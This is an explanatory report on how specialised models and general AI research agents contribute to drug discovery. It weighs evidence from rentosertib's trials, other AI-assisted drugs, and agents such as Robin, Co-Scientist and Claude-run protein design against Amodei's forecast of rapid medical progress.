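Alerts, image readers and chatbots all help deliver medicine that already exists. Amodei's forecast is mainly about new medicine, and for more than a decade drug companies have used specialised models to look for it.

### From a target to an approved drug

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does. Researchers start with a target, a protein whose activity seems to drive a disease. They look for a molecule that attaches to it, then alter that molecule until it binds tightly, has little effect on other proteins, dissolves, and stays in the body long enough to work. They then test the resulting candidate in animals for toxicity and dose.

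Phase 1 trials usually give the drug to a few dozen healthy people to check its safety and how the body absorbs and clears it. Phase 2 trials look for signs that it works, typically in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing drug in hundreds or thousands of patients.

| Stage | Typical time | Drugs that go on to the next stage | Where specialised models act |
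|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 2.5–4 years | | Ranking targets, predicting protein shapes, proposing molecules |
| Animal tests | 0.5–2 years | | Predicting toxicity |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | Little |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | Choosing patients, forecasting results |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | Choosing patients, forecasting results |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | Little |

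The figures for trials and review come from the US trade group BIO, which analysed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. The time from target to candidate is the conventional figure given by Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that sells AI drug-discovery software and develops its own drugs. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of the field's failures, gives three to six years for the whole path from target to phase 1, and the time for animal tests is what remains after subtracting the time from target to candidate.

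Multiplying BIO's rates gives about an 8% chance that a drug entering phase 1 will reach the market. Cancer drugs do worse. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that fewer than 5% get through all three phases, and that the trials take 10.8 years and cost $671 million on average, including the cost of failures.

Specialised models are used mostly in the stage shown in the first row of the table, which takes about a fifth to a quarter of the total time. Halving that stage would bring a drug to patients one or two years sooner.

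### What AlphaFold can and cannot tell a chemist

A chemist who knows the shape of a target protein can see the pocket where a drug might fit. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the protein's sequence of amino acids. The program first gathers related sequences from other species. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one makes up for a change in the other. A neural network trained on roughly 170,000 measured shapes then uses this information to predict coordinates for the protein's atoms, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

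An AlphaFold prediction doesn't show whether the protein causes a disease or whether blocking it would help a patient. It usually shows one shape, but proteins move, and the pocket where a drug binds often changes shape when the drug enters. AlphaFold 2, which most of the research used, predicts the protein's structure without the drug. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also predict how a small molecule sits in the pocket.

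Independent tests of AlphaFold 2 in drug discovery have had mixed results. Most use docking, in which software tries a molecule in many positions in a protein's binding pocket and scores the fit. Masha Karelina and colleagues at Stanford University found in 2023 that AlphaFold's pockets were nearly as accurate as laboratory ones. But docking known drugs into them gave the right position no more often than docking into older computer models, and much less often than docking into measured structures. Felix Wong and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried in 2022 to predict which bacterial proteins antibiotics bind to. Their predictions had an AUC of 0.48, no better than chance, and they concluded that software for modelling drug-protein interactions needed to improve.

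The most encouraging test came from Jiankun Lyu and colleagues in 2024. They docked very large virtual libraries of molecules into AlphaFold's models of two receptors, then tested hundreds of the molecules in the laboratory. About as many bound as when the team started from measured structures.

AlphaFold is therefore most useful when nobody has measured the target's shape. Insilico reported in 2023 that it had found a weak inhibitor of one such protein, CDK20, in 30 days, making only seven molecules. This shortened an early step, but the improved version still bound CDK20 about 130 times more weakly than the company's lung drug, rentosertib, binds its own target.

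### How models chose rentosertib's target and designed the molecule

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) gradually scars the lungs, and its cause is unknown. Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, reports about 5 million patients worldwide and a median survival of two to four years after diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico looked for a new drug target. Its PandaOmics software combines many models that each rank genes by how promising they look. Some use data from patients' lung tissue, and others use maps of how proteins interact or the text of research papers, grant applications and trial records. To check the method, the company trained the models on data from before a certain date and tested whether they could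 predict which targets drug companies took up later. This measures how well the software predicts the industry's interests, but most of the industry's targets fail.

The researchers told the software to consider only kinases, a family of enzymes that switch other proteins on and off, and to filter for novel targets that a small molecule could reach. The software ranked a kinase called TNIK highest. Earlier papers had linked TNIK to several pathways that drive scarring, and other scientists had made a TNIK inhibitor, NCB-0846, as a possible cancer drug. But nobody had studied TNIK as a target for treating IPF.

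Laboratories had already measured TNIK's shape with other inhibitors attached. The researchers chose which pocket to fill and specified that the new molecule should form a hydrogen bond there and have a part that reaches into a cavity at the back. Chemistry42, another Insilico program, ran 30 generative models in parallel. The models proposed structures, scored them and shared the scores with one another.

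Insilico then made and tested the most promising molecules. The early ones bound tightly, but liver enzymes broke them down quickly, they dissolved poorly, and they interfered with enzymes that clear other drugs. Further rounds of design produced rentosertib, which reduced scarring in mice and rats.

The work took about 18 months from choosing the target to naming the candidate. *AI Meets IPF*, the developers' own account, puts the time from the project's start to the first clinical trial at 30 months. Both times are well below the usual figures. The comparison probably overstates what the software contributed, because TNIK was an easier target than many. It belonged to a well-studied family, its shape was known, and chemists had already shown that a small molecule could block it.

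### The phase 2a trial

Researchers first tested rentosertib in healthy volunteers, where side effects were mostly mild, and then in patients. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the patient trial, which mainly tested safety. Researchers randomly assigned 71 Chinese patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, with about 18 people in each group. Patients also took their usual medicines, and neither they nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug.

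The result that drew attention was the change in forced vital capacity (FVC), a secondary measure. FVC is the amount of air a person can force out after a full breath, and it falls steadily in IPF. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that FVC rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking the highest dose once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo.

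That is a difference of about 119 mL, but it is very uncertain because the groups were so small. The trial report in *Nature Medicine* gives 95% confidence intervals of 11 to 186 mL for the high-dose group and −116 to 76 mL for the placebo group, so the true difference could be anything from about zero to 240 mL.

The result is also surprisingly large. In the phase 3 trial of nerandomilast, an IPF drug the FDA approved in October 2025, patients on the higher dose lost about 69 mL less lung capacity over a year than those on placebo. Rentosertib may be a much better drug, but impressive results in small trials are often partly due to chance.

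The side effects mainly involved the liver and gut. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from the lead investigator's hospital, reports diarrhoea and abnormal liver function in 14.8% of patients each, which matches 8 of the 54 people who took the drug. Seven patients stopped treatment because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, an older IPF drug that can harm the liver. Only 67% of patients on the highest dose (12 of 18) finished the course, compared with 88% on placebo. These dropouts add to the uncertainty about the drug's effect on lung function, since the patients who stopped may have been doing worse than those who stayed.

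### Rentosertib in late 2026

Insilico went straight to phase 3 in China without a phase 2b trial, which would normally settle the dose in a larger group, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, reports that the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres and compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks. The main endpoint is the yearly decline in FVC. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient had received a dose. Because every patient takes part for a year, results are unlikely before 2028.

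If patients' yearly changes in FVC have a standard deviation of 250 mL and half of the patients receive the placebo, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 78 mL. That is enough if two thirds of the phase 2a difference is real, but it may not be enough to detect a benefit the size of nerandomilast's. *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that nerandomilast's trial treated 1,177 patients.

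*The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that bexotegrast, another IPF drug, slowed the loss of lung function in a 12-week phase 2 trial. According to Fierce Biotech's *Pliant ends lung disease program after assessing rise in adverse events*, its maker, Pliant Therapeutics, then stopped a larger trial because patients on the drug had more IPF-related problems than those on placebo, and later ended the programme.

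### The most advanced AI-assisted drugs

Rentosertib has the strongest claim to be an AI drug from start to finish, but other drugs that used AI for part of the work are further along in development.

| Drug | Disease | What the software did | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | COVID-19 | Suggested a new use for an arthritis drug | FDA approval for this use in 2022 |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped design a molecule for a known target | Beat a rival in phase 3; FDA decision due in March 2027 |
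| Rentosertib | IPF | Ranked the target and proposed molecules | Phase 3 under way |
| REC-994 | Brain blood vessel disorder | Suggested a new use for an old compound | Dropped after weak phase 2 results |
| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Helped choose the target | Failed in phase 2 |
| EXS-21546 | Cancer | Helped design the molecule | Stopped in early trials |
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Helped design the molecule | Dropped after phase 1 |

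Zasocitinib has the best phase 3 results of any drug whose molecule came partly from such software. Nimbus Therapeutics designed the drug, now owned by Takeda, with the software company Schrödinger, whose programs use physics to estimate how tightly a molecule will bind. It blocks TYK2, an immune-signalling enzyme that Bristol Myers Squibb's deucravacitinib (Sotyktu) already targeted. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports that in a head-to-head trial in plaque psoriasis, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at 16 weeks, against 13.9% on deucravacitinib. The two drugs were similarly well tolerated, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

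Clear skin matters to patients, so this result is better evidence of benefit than a 12-week change in lung capacity. Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the gap to the drug's selectivity for TYK2 and to how long it blocks an inflammatory signal. Chemists can optimise a molecule for selectivity with or without design software, and no trial can show how good a drug they would have found without the software.

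Baricitinib is the only drug in the table shown to save lives in the use that AI suggested. In February 2020 Peter Richardson and colleagues at the company BenevolentAI proposed it for the new coronavirus after searching existing drugs with software that links facts from the medical literature. In the British RECOVERY trial, 12% of hospital patients given baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those given usual care alone. The software saved years because the drug had already passed its safety tests. But the proposal rested largely on the idea that baricitinib would keep the virus out of cells, while its benefit probably comes from calming the immune system, as it does in arthritis. Doctors were already testing other drugs that work this way, so they might have tried baricitinib without the software.

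The failures had different causes. Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy. Exscientia stopped developing EXS-21546 after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of the same kind would not work well. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that DSP-1181 had a good safety profile when its developers abandoned it, and notes that such decisions often depend on business strategy as well as the molecule.

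### Whether AI-found molecules pass trials more often

The main count, a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues summarised in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, covers 75 drugs and vaccines that AI-focused companies had put into human trials since 2015. Of the 24 with phase 1 results, 21 succeeded (about 87%), compared with a historical range of 40% to 65%. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the industry's usual rate.

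Because there are so few drugs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide. The phase 1 interval is 69% to 96%, so the advantage there is probably not due to chance alone. The phase 2 interval is 17% to 69%, which is consistent with a success rate anywhere from well below the industry's to double it. The rates also depend on how success is defined. A drug like DSP-1181, which was safe but went no further, could count as a success or a failure, and reclassifying three of the 21 phase 1 successes as failures would lower that rate to 75%.

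*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains this pattern. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, and software is good at producing molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. Cautious choices may also contribute to the phase 1 advantage. Andreas Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, point out that most AI programmes work with established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

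BIO's success rates show how much it would help if more drugs passed phase 1. The table shows how many drugs would have to enter each phase to produce 79 approvals.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIO's rates throughout | 1,000 | 520 | 150 |
| Phase 1 success raised from 52% to 87.5% | 594 | 520 | 150 |
| Phase 2 success raised in the same proportion, from 29% to 49% | 594 | 309 | 150 |

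Better molecules alone would remove about 400 phase 1 trials, which are the cheapest kind. Choosing better targets would remove those and more than 200 phase 2 trials, and would spare thousands of patients from taking drugs that do not work.

More results are coming. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites an analysis presented at this year's American Society of Clinical Oncology meeting that counted 117 "AI-enabled" drugs in human trials, 60 of which had completed phase 1.

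### What "discovered by AI" means

These counts depend on a loose label. Jayatunga's list includes molecules that software designed, old drugs that it matched to new diseases, and ordinary molecules aimed at targets it suggested. IntuitionLabs notes that the FDA does not classify drugs by whether AI helped to find them, so which one was approved first depends on the definition used. *AI Meets IPF* said in 2025 that no drug from AI-powered discovery had passed clinical testing, although baricitinib had been approved for COVID-19 three years earlier. Companies that sell AI also have an incentive to apply the label broadly.

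Rentosertib can fairly be called "discovered with AI", but "discovered by AI" overstates the software's role. The software made substantial contributions by ranking TNIK first as a target and proposing new structures. People decided to look only at kinases, chose the pocket, made and tested the molecules, and designed the trials. Other researchers might have reached TNIK before long, since a separate study found that NCB-0846, the earlier inhibitor, reduces liver scarring in mice. "Discovered with AI" fits zasocitinib less well, because the target was already known and much of the software's work was physics calculation.

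All of this software is narrow in Aguirre's sense, though PandaOmics includes language models that process text. People did the general work of connecting one tool's output to the next. A general agent could take over some of that work, as language-model agents that plan research have begun to do, but the whole stage took only 18 months for rentosertib. A general system would help far more if its wider knowledge of biology let it choose targets whose drugs work in phase 2. The four successes in ten trials are little evidence that specialised models can do this yet, and no general system has a comparable record in patients.

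## General AI agents in biomedical research

Research agents use a general-purpose language model to read papers, propose hypotheses, run other software, plan experiments and interpret the results. They take over some of the planning that people did in the rentosertib project.

### How a research agent works

A scientist gives the agent a goal, such as finding an existing drug to treat a disease. The agent's language model writes a first step, which may be a literature search, some analysis code or a call to a specialised program. A controlling program carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. *OpenScientist* describes an open-source agent of that name that runs ten such rounds unless the user asks for more.

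Many systems run several copies of one model with different instructions. In Google's Co-Scientist, which uses the Gemini model, one agent proposes hypotheses, a second looks for flaws in them, a third ranks them and a fourth rewrites the best ones. Other agents group similar ideas and pass general lessons back to the rest.

The ranking usually works like a sports tournament, with a model judging hypotheses two at a time. Robin, an agent from the research lab FutureHouse, turns the results into scores with a standard formula:

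P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

where s is the strength of each hypothesis. A hypothesis of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Thirty hypotheses make 435 possible pairs, and Robin's judge compares a random 300 of them. Co-Scientist uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, which is the same formula on a different scale.

A hypothesis that the judging model scores highly may still be wrong. FutureHouse tuned Robin's judge to agree with human experts, and on average about seven of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten. However, when the experts saw the same pair of hypotheses twice, they made the same choice only 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only experiments can settle which hypothesis is right, and in most of these projects people run them.

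### Robin and macular degeneration

Dry age-related macular degeneration destroys central vision and has few treatments. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) entered the name of the disease into their system, Robin, which reviewed 151 papers, listed ten mechanisms that might cause the damage, and ranked them along with a laboratory test for each. The top-ranked mechanism involved the cells behind the retina that swallow worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells, and Robin suggested looking for drugs that increase this swallowing.

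After reviewing about 400 more papers, Robin ranked 30 candidate treatments, and the researchers tested the top five. They fed the cells fluorescent beads instead of the material Robin had suggested because the beads were easier to get. Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, processed the measurements. One of the five, a laboratory chemical called Y-27632 that blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells swallow more beads. Robin recommended measuring which genes the chemical switched on, and the strongest lead was a threefold rise in ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells.

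The researchers then tested ten drugs from a second round of proposals. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Finch calculated that it increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human scientist who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The two analyses differed by a background correction, but it was too small to explain the gap. The researchers used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, so the experiment does not show that ripasudil is the stronger drug.

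The idea was partly new. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that the ROCK blocker Y-27632 helps weak retinal cells swallow more, and *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform* (Schreiter, Vafia et al., 2020) had already described a search for compounds that boost the same function. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, some readers called the result obvious in retrospect. FutureHouse replied that, as far as it knew, nobody had proposed ROCK blockers for the dry form of the disease, but agreed that the drug needs more testing.

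*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Nature* published the work in May 2026 with an additional test in retinal cells from human donors. The 2025 preprint announced "a novel treatment", but the more modest published abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), refers to promising candidates.

Robin also needed little autonomy. Ghareeb and colleagues found that it almost always called its tools in the same order, so they replaced the agent with a fixed sequence of steps, which was more stable.

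### Google's Co-Scientist

In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested their system on three biomedical problems. Experts guided it in each case and chose which ideas to test in the laboratory.

The first problem was to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Oncologists chose five drugs from Co-Scientist's top 30, and three of them killed or slowed leukaemia cells in a dish. The most potent, binimetinib, is already used to treat melanoma and had shown limited benefit in a phase 2 trial in patients with relapsed leukaemia. Co-Scientist suggested giving it earlier in the disease, before other treatments, which that trial had not tested.

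The researchers then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one, a compound called KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while the same effect on non-cancerous blood cells took 180 nanomolar. That 18-fold gap is the headline result, but two of the other three leukaemia lines took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to stop those cancers would harm normal cells first.

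For the second problem, liver scarring, Co-Scientist proposed targeting enzymes that control which genes are active. Experts selected three, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown in the laboratory. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is an approved cancer treatment.

The third problem tested reasoning. A team at Imperial College London had worked out, but not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. The DNA borrows tails from many different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. In two days, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first. It could not have looked up the answer, but the team had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take their tails from phages, so Co-Scientist only had to work out that the tails come from many kinds of phage.

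Experts also ranked Co-Scientist's proposals against those of three ordinary language models on 11 research goals. They preferred Co-Scientist's, but only slightly. Its average rank was 2.36 out of 4, where equally good systems would each average 2.5. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

### Protein binders designed by Claude

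Designing a small protein that attaches to a chosen target used to take a specialist weeks or months. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which two Claude models did this for 15 targets. Claude chose where on each target to aim, ran several specialised design programs, used others to predict whether the designs would fold and bind, and picked 30 designs per target. People wrote the instructions, approved requests such as network access, and ordered the proteins. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested them.

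Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound their targets, and only one target had no confirmed binder. Depending on the model and set-up, 23% to 35% of designs worked, compared with 10% to 15% in typical projects. For at least four targets, the best design bound at least as tightly as any published one.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the general model. The figure for typical projects comes from a public collection of other people's designs, many of them for different targets. No expert had the same design programs and computing time, up to 12,500 hours on a high-end chip in the larger sessions. Claude's highest rate, 35%, came when it worked on one target at a time, but it then had up to 2,500 chip-hours per target, compared with fewer than 1,000 when it handled all the targets together.

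The instructions also contained about 30,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words, of advice on protein design. The agent therefore combined a general model, narrow design programs and a good deal of written human expertise. The more capable of the two models did not always do better, since only the weaker one, Opus 4.8, produced binders for TNFα, an inflammation signal that several blockbuster drugs target.

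The designs were new, but most of the targets were standard benchmarks. Anthropic notes that small binding proteins are not a common type of drug and that tight binding is only the first step towards making a drug.

### An enzyme system that nobody had looked for

Anthropic's second result of 2026 came from an open-ended search. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had Claude agents search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists use in many laboratory techniques. 凤凰网's *AI新药摸到返老还童门槛？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 950 agents worked for 21 hours. The agents collected more than 200,000 of the enzymes and narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20.

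While reading the DNA around one candidate enzyme, an agent found a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that became a gene-editing tool, which scientists also first noticed as odd repeats. The enzyme had appeared in earlier studies, but nobody had connected it with the repeats and a neighbouring gene. Anthropic's scientists then did all the laboratory work and found that when a phage carrying the system infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the repeats produce a set of separate short RNAs.

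Claude discovered a new CRISPR-like enzyme system, but nobody yet knows what it does (Constantin, 2026). If it doesn't cut or copy DNA in a way that researchers can direct, it may never be useful in medicine.

The discovery of this system is still the best example of what breadth can add. Ordinary search programs sort sequences by features that someone has specified in advance, so they miss oddities that nobody expected. Yoon and colleagues point out that human experts can spot such oddities but can't read billions of sequences. A simple program could have found this system if someone had programmed it to look for repeats next to this enzyme, but nobody had thought to do so.

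### Agents that analyse existing data

Other agents look for patterns in existing data. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* describes a system of about 37,000 agents, organised like a drug company, with a virtual chief scientific officer delegating to specialists. The system analysed 55,984 clinical trials and linked their results to how specific each drug's target is to one type of cell. Drug companies could use such a link to choose better targets. But the analysis was retrospective, and companies may choose cell-specific targets more often in diseases they already understand well. Testing the link would require picking new targets this way and seeing whether the drugs work more often.

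Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, had experts judge OpenScientist on five problems. In one, the agent built a formula that predicted people's survival from proteins in their blood, and the formula also worked on people whose data the agent had not seen. Testing on unseen data is a strong check on a prediction, but it can't show whether the proteins cause early death, which a drug developer would need to know.

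### Time saved at research institutes

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced partnerships with the Allen Institute, which publishes large maps of the brain and its cells, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which runs the Janelia research campus. The Allen Institute plans to use agents to label and organise data, classify brain cells, analyse different kinds of measurement together and design DNA. HHMI wants agents that connect laboratory instruments and analysis software with a record of what researchers already know.

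Both announcements are about the work between discoveries. In Goldman (2026), *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, Anthropic's Jonah Cool describes a laboratory that wants to run 100 experiments but can pay for only 10, and asks an agent which ones to choose. In its announcement, the Allen Institute aims to cut work "from months to hours", but neither institute has published a measured saving.

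Other measurements suggest that the time an agent saves depends on which human process it is compared with. In Anthropic's chemistry test, Claude took 23 minutes to process raw data on a compound's structure and 19 minutes to process raw data on its purity, and its answers matched the contract laboratory's. Chemists typically spend half an hour to an hour on a sample, but the laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on work for the structure data. Its full report took four days, mostly because samples wait their turn. An agent that starts immediately removes that wait, but a second chemist would too. Roberts and colleagues say that OpenScientist did in minutes what takes people months, but they estimated the human time themselves.

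### General agents that work through narrow tools

Nearly all of these agents depend on narrow tools. The clearest measurement of this dependence comes from Biomni, a biology agent from Stanford. According to *A Research Agent for All Biology*, Biomni correctly diagnosed about 85% of patients from their full genomes, while the same kind of language model without Biomni's tools and databases correctly diagnosed 5%. Expert judges gave Biomni's plans for copying pieces of DNA about 4.5 out of 5 and rated them as highly as plans by human experts.

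Narrow tools also prevent mistakes. Anthropic found that agents were unreliable at fetching genetic sequences from public databases until they had a conventional program for the job, after which they were almost always right. Unlike a conventional program, a language model may produce a slightly different search each time.

Companies now deliberately combine general models with specialised ones. Anthropic connects its Claude Science product to Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, and to Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, which predict the shapes of proteins and the molecules attached to them. Adaptyv Bio, which tested Claude's designs, describes three layers in which a general model plans, specialised models design, and an automated laboratory measures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents a slightly different approach, a language model made for biology and drug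 discovery that is broader than a design program and narrower than a general assistant.

The results therefore do not divide neatly between general agents and narrow tools. Who does the planning can vary, and in several cases an expert could have done it.

| Result | Furthest test so far | Could an expert with narrow tools have reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ripasudil for macular degeneration | Human retinal cells | Probably, since the main clue was in print |
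| Binimetinib for leukaemia | Cell lines for the new use | Yes, doctors had already tried it in relapsed patients |
| KIRA6 for leukaemia | Cell lines | Probably, because its target was already under study in this cancer |
| Protein binders | Binding to the target in a laboratory | Yes, with weeks or months of work per target |
| Enzyme system with repeats | Infected bacteria | Only by reading the right stretch of DNA |
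| Cell-specific drug targets | Records of past trials | Yes, with a large team to read the records |

In most rows, the agent's advantage is speed and the amount of material it can read. This can matter a great deal, because a researcher who needs months for each protein target may never get to the fifteenth.

### Objections and replies

Critics often say that agents rediscover what scientists already know. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a laboratory test can confirm that a result is right, but whether it is new has to be checked separately. Ghareeb and colleagues reply that connecting known facts is useful because medicine is slow to do it. For example, scientists understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib works by 2010 but took another ten years to find that it might protect hearing, an effect that follows from the same mechanism. An agent that made such connections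 within months would help patients even if every fact were already published.

A second objection is that developers report their successes without a fair comparison. Four of the eight single drugs that Co-Scientist proposed and experts selected for leukaemia worked in cells. If drugs an oncologist chose without AI worked a quarter of the time, four or more of eight would still work by luck in about 11% of such experiments. Nobody tested drugs chosen without AI, or at random, so the AI's contribution is unknown. The experts' selection also affects the count.

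The developers have at least reported failures within their experiments. Gottweis and colleagues name the four drugs that did little or nothing, and Anthropic reports that none of 90 designs for one bacterial protein had confirmed binding. Whole projects that produced nothing are harder to find out about. Ghareeb and colleagues published Robin's ideas for ten more diseases but no experiments testing them.

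Mistakes can also compound. Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&amp;D mistake*, describes an agent that made a small error and asks what happens when later decisions depend on it. The gap between Finch's 7.5-fold and the human's 1.75-fold increase is a mild example. Both analyses favoured ripasudil, so the error did not change the next step, but it could have with a less clear-cut drug. Robin can run each analysis ten times and look for agreement, which removes random errors but not ones that every run repeats.

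The last objection is that few agents complete the whole cycle of research alone. In July 2026, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* found no verified case of an agent making a new discovery and confirming it experimentally from start to finish. The systems that reason most independently, such as Robin, still needed people to do the laboratory work. A month later, Marinka Zitnik of Harvard University wrote that laboratories had confirmed findings by several agents, but that evidence for the full cycle was "still often anecdotal" (*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, 2026).

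Some newer systems come closer. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports that Eve, a robot at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, now uses language models to choose questions about brewer's yeast, design experiments and interpret the results with little human help. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a target. When a laboratory test showed that many of the designs also bound to the wrong targets, the agents traced the problem to certain shared sequences and switched to other designs, which were more selective.

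Yeast and aptamers suit a closed cycle because the experiments are small, cheap and similar to one another. Eve's predecessor Adam, built before language models existed, could start about 1,000 experiments a day on yeast genes, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*. A narrow system was therefore the first to achieve complete autonomy in the laboratory. General models have widened the range of questions, but mostly in projects where people still do the experiments.

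None of these treatment ideas has reached patients. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that Co-Scientist's leukaemia results are evidence about cells, not clinical benefit. Rentosertib, which came from specialised models, is already in phase 3, but comparing the agents with it is unfair because the oldest of their results dates from 2025. Rentosertib took 30 months from project start to first human trial. At that pace, a new molecule an agent proposed in February 2025 would enter its first human trial in August 2027. An approved drug such as ripasudil could enter trials sooner.

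## Whether intelligence is what holds back new treatments

Amodei's forecast is about much stronger systems than today's research agents, with millions of copies working at once, so the modest record of these agents does not settle whether he is right. It is more useful to ask which parts of the long wait for a new treatment greater intelligence could shorten and which have other causes.

### Amodei's forecast

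In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help biology when other things are scarce. He compares the problem to an air force, which gains little from extra pilots once it runs out of planes. Experiments are slow because cells must grow and animals must age. Good data are rare because most measurements mix the effect of interest with thousands of others. Living things are so complex that nobody can predict well what changing one part will do. Human institutions add another limit once a drug reaches clinical trials.

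Many biologists conclude that AI can analyse data but can't improve them. Amodei answers that his virtual biologist could improve the data by directing robots or people in the laboratory and by inventing new measurement methods.

He bases his case for a large speed-up on the history of biology. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, usually a technique for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. The same few people often make several of them, many could have come years earlier, and some began as small side projects. To him this suggests that talent is scarcer than money or equipment, so powerful AI could make such discoveries ten times as often. Most of them don't depend on one another, so AI researchers could pursue many at once. His figure of 50 to 100 years of progress in five or ten years comes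 from that tenfold rate. He doubts that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

CRISPR is his main example of a late discovery. Scientists noticed its repeated DNA sequences in 1987 and turned it into an editing tool in 2012. Part of that delay was a failure to see connections, since the first strong clue to its purpose came in 2005 from comparing DNA sequences in databases. But part of it was a wait for data, because even a brilliant researcher in 1990 would have had too few sequences to compare. Laboratories also had to show that the system protects bacteria and work out how its enzyme cuts. Repeated success by the same scientists may reflect talent, but famous scientists also get more money and better laboratories.

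Amodei expects trials to speed up too. He argues that they are slow in large part because they test drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and detecting such a small gain takes a large trial. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He says trials would not prevent radical change within five to ten years if a drug took about a year from start to finish and needed only a few tries.

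Amodei has since repeated the forecast with fewer conditions. In 2024 he counted the years from the arrival of powerful AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that calls for slower AI development, Amodei (2026) now writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In November he promised investors that AI would end cancer and Alzheimer's within a decade, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* that Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, and other doctors called that timeline impossible.

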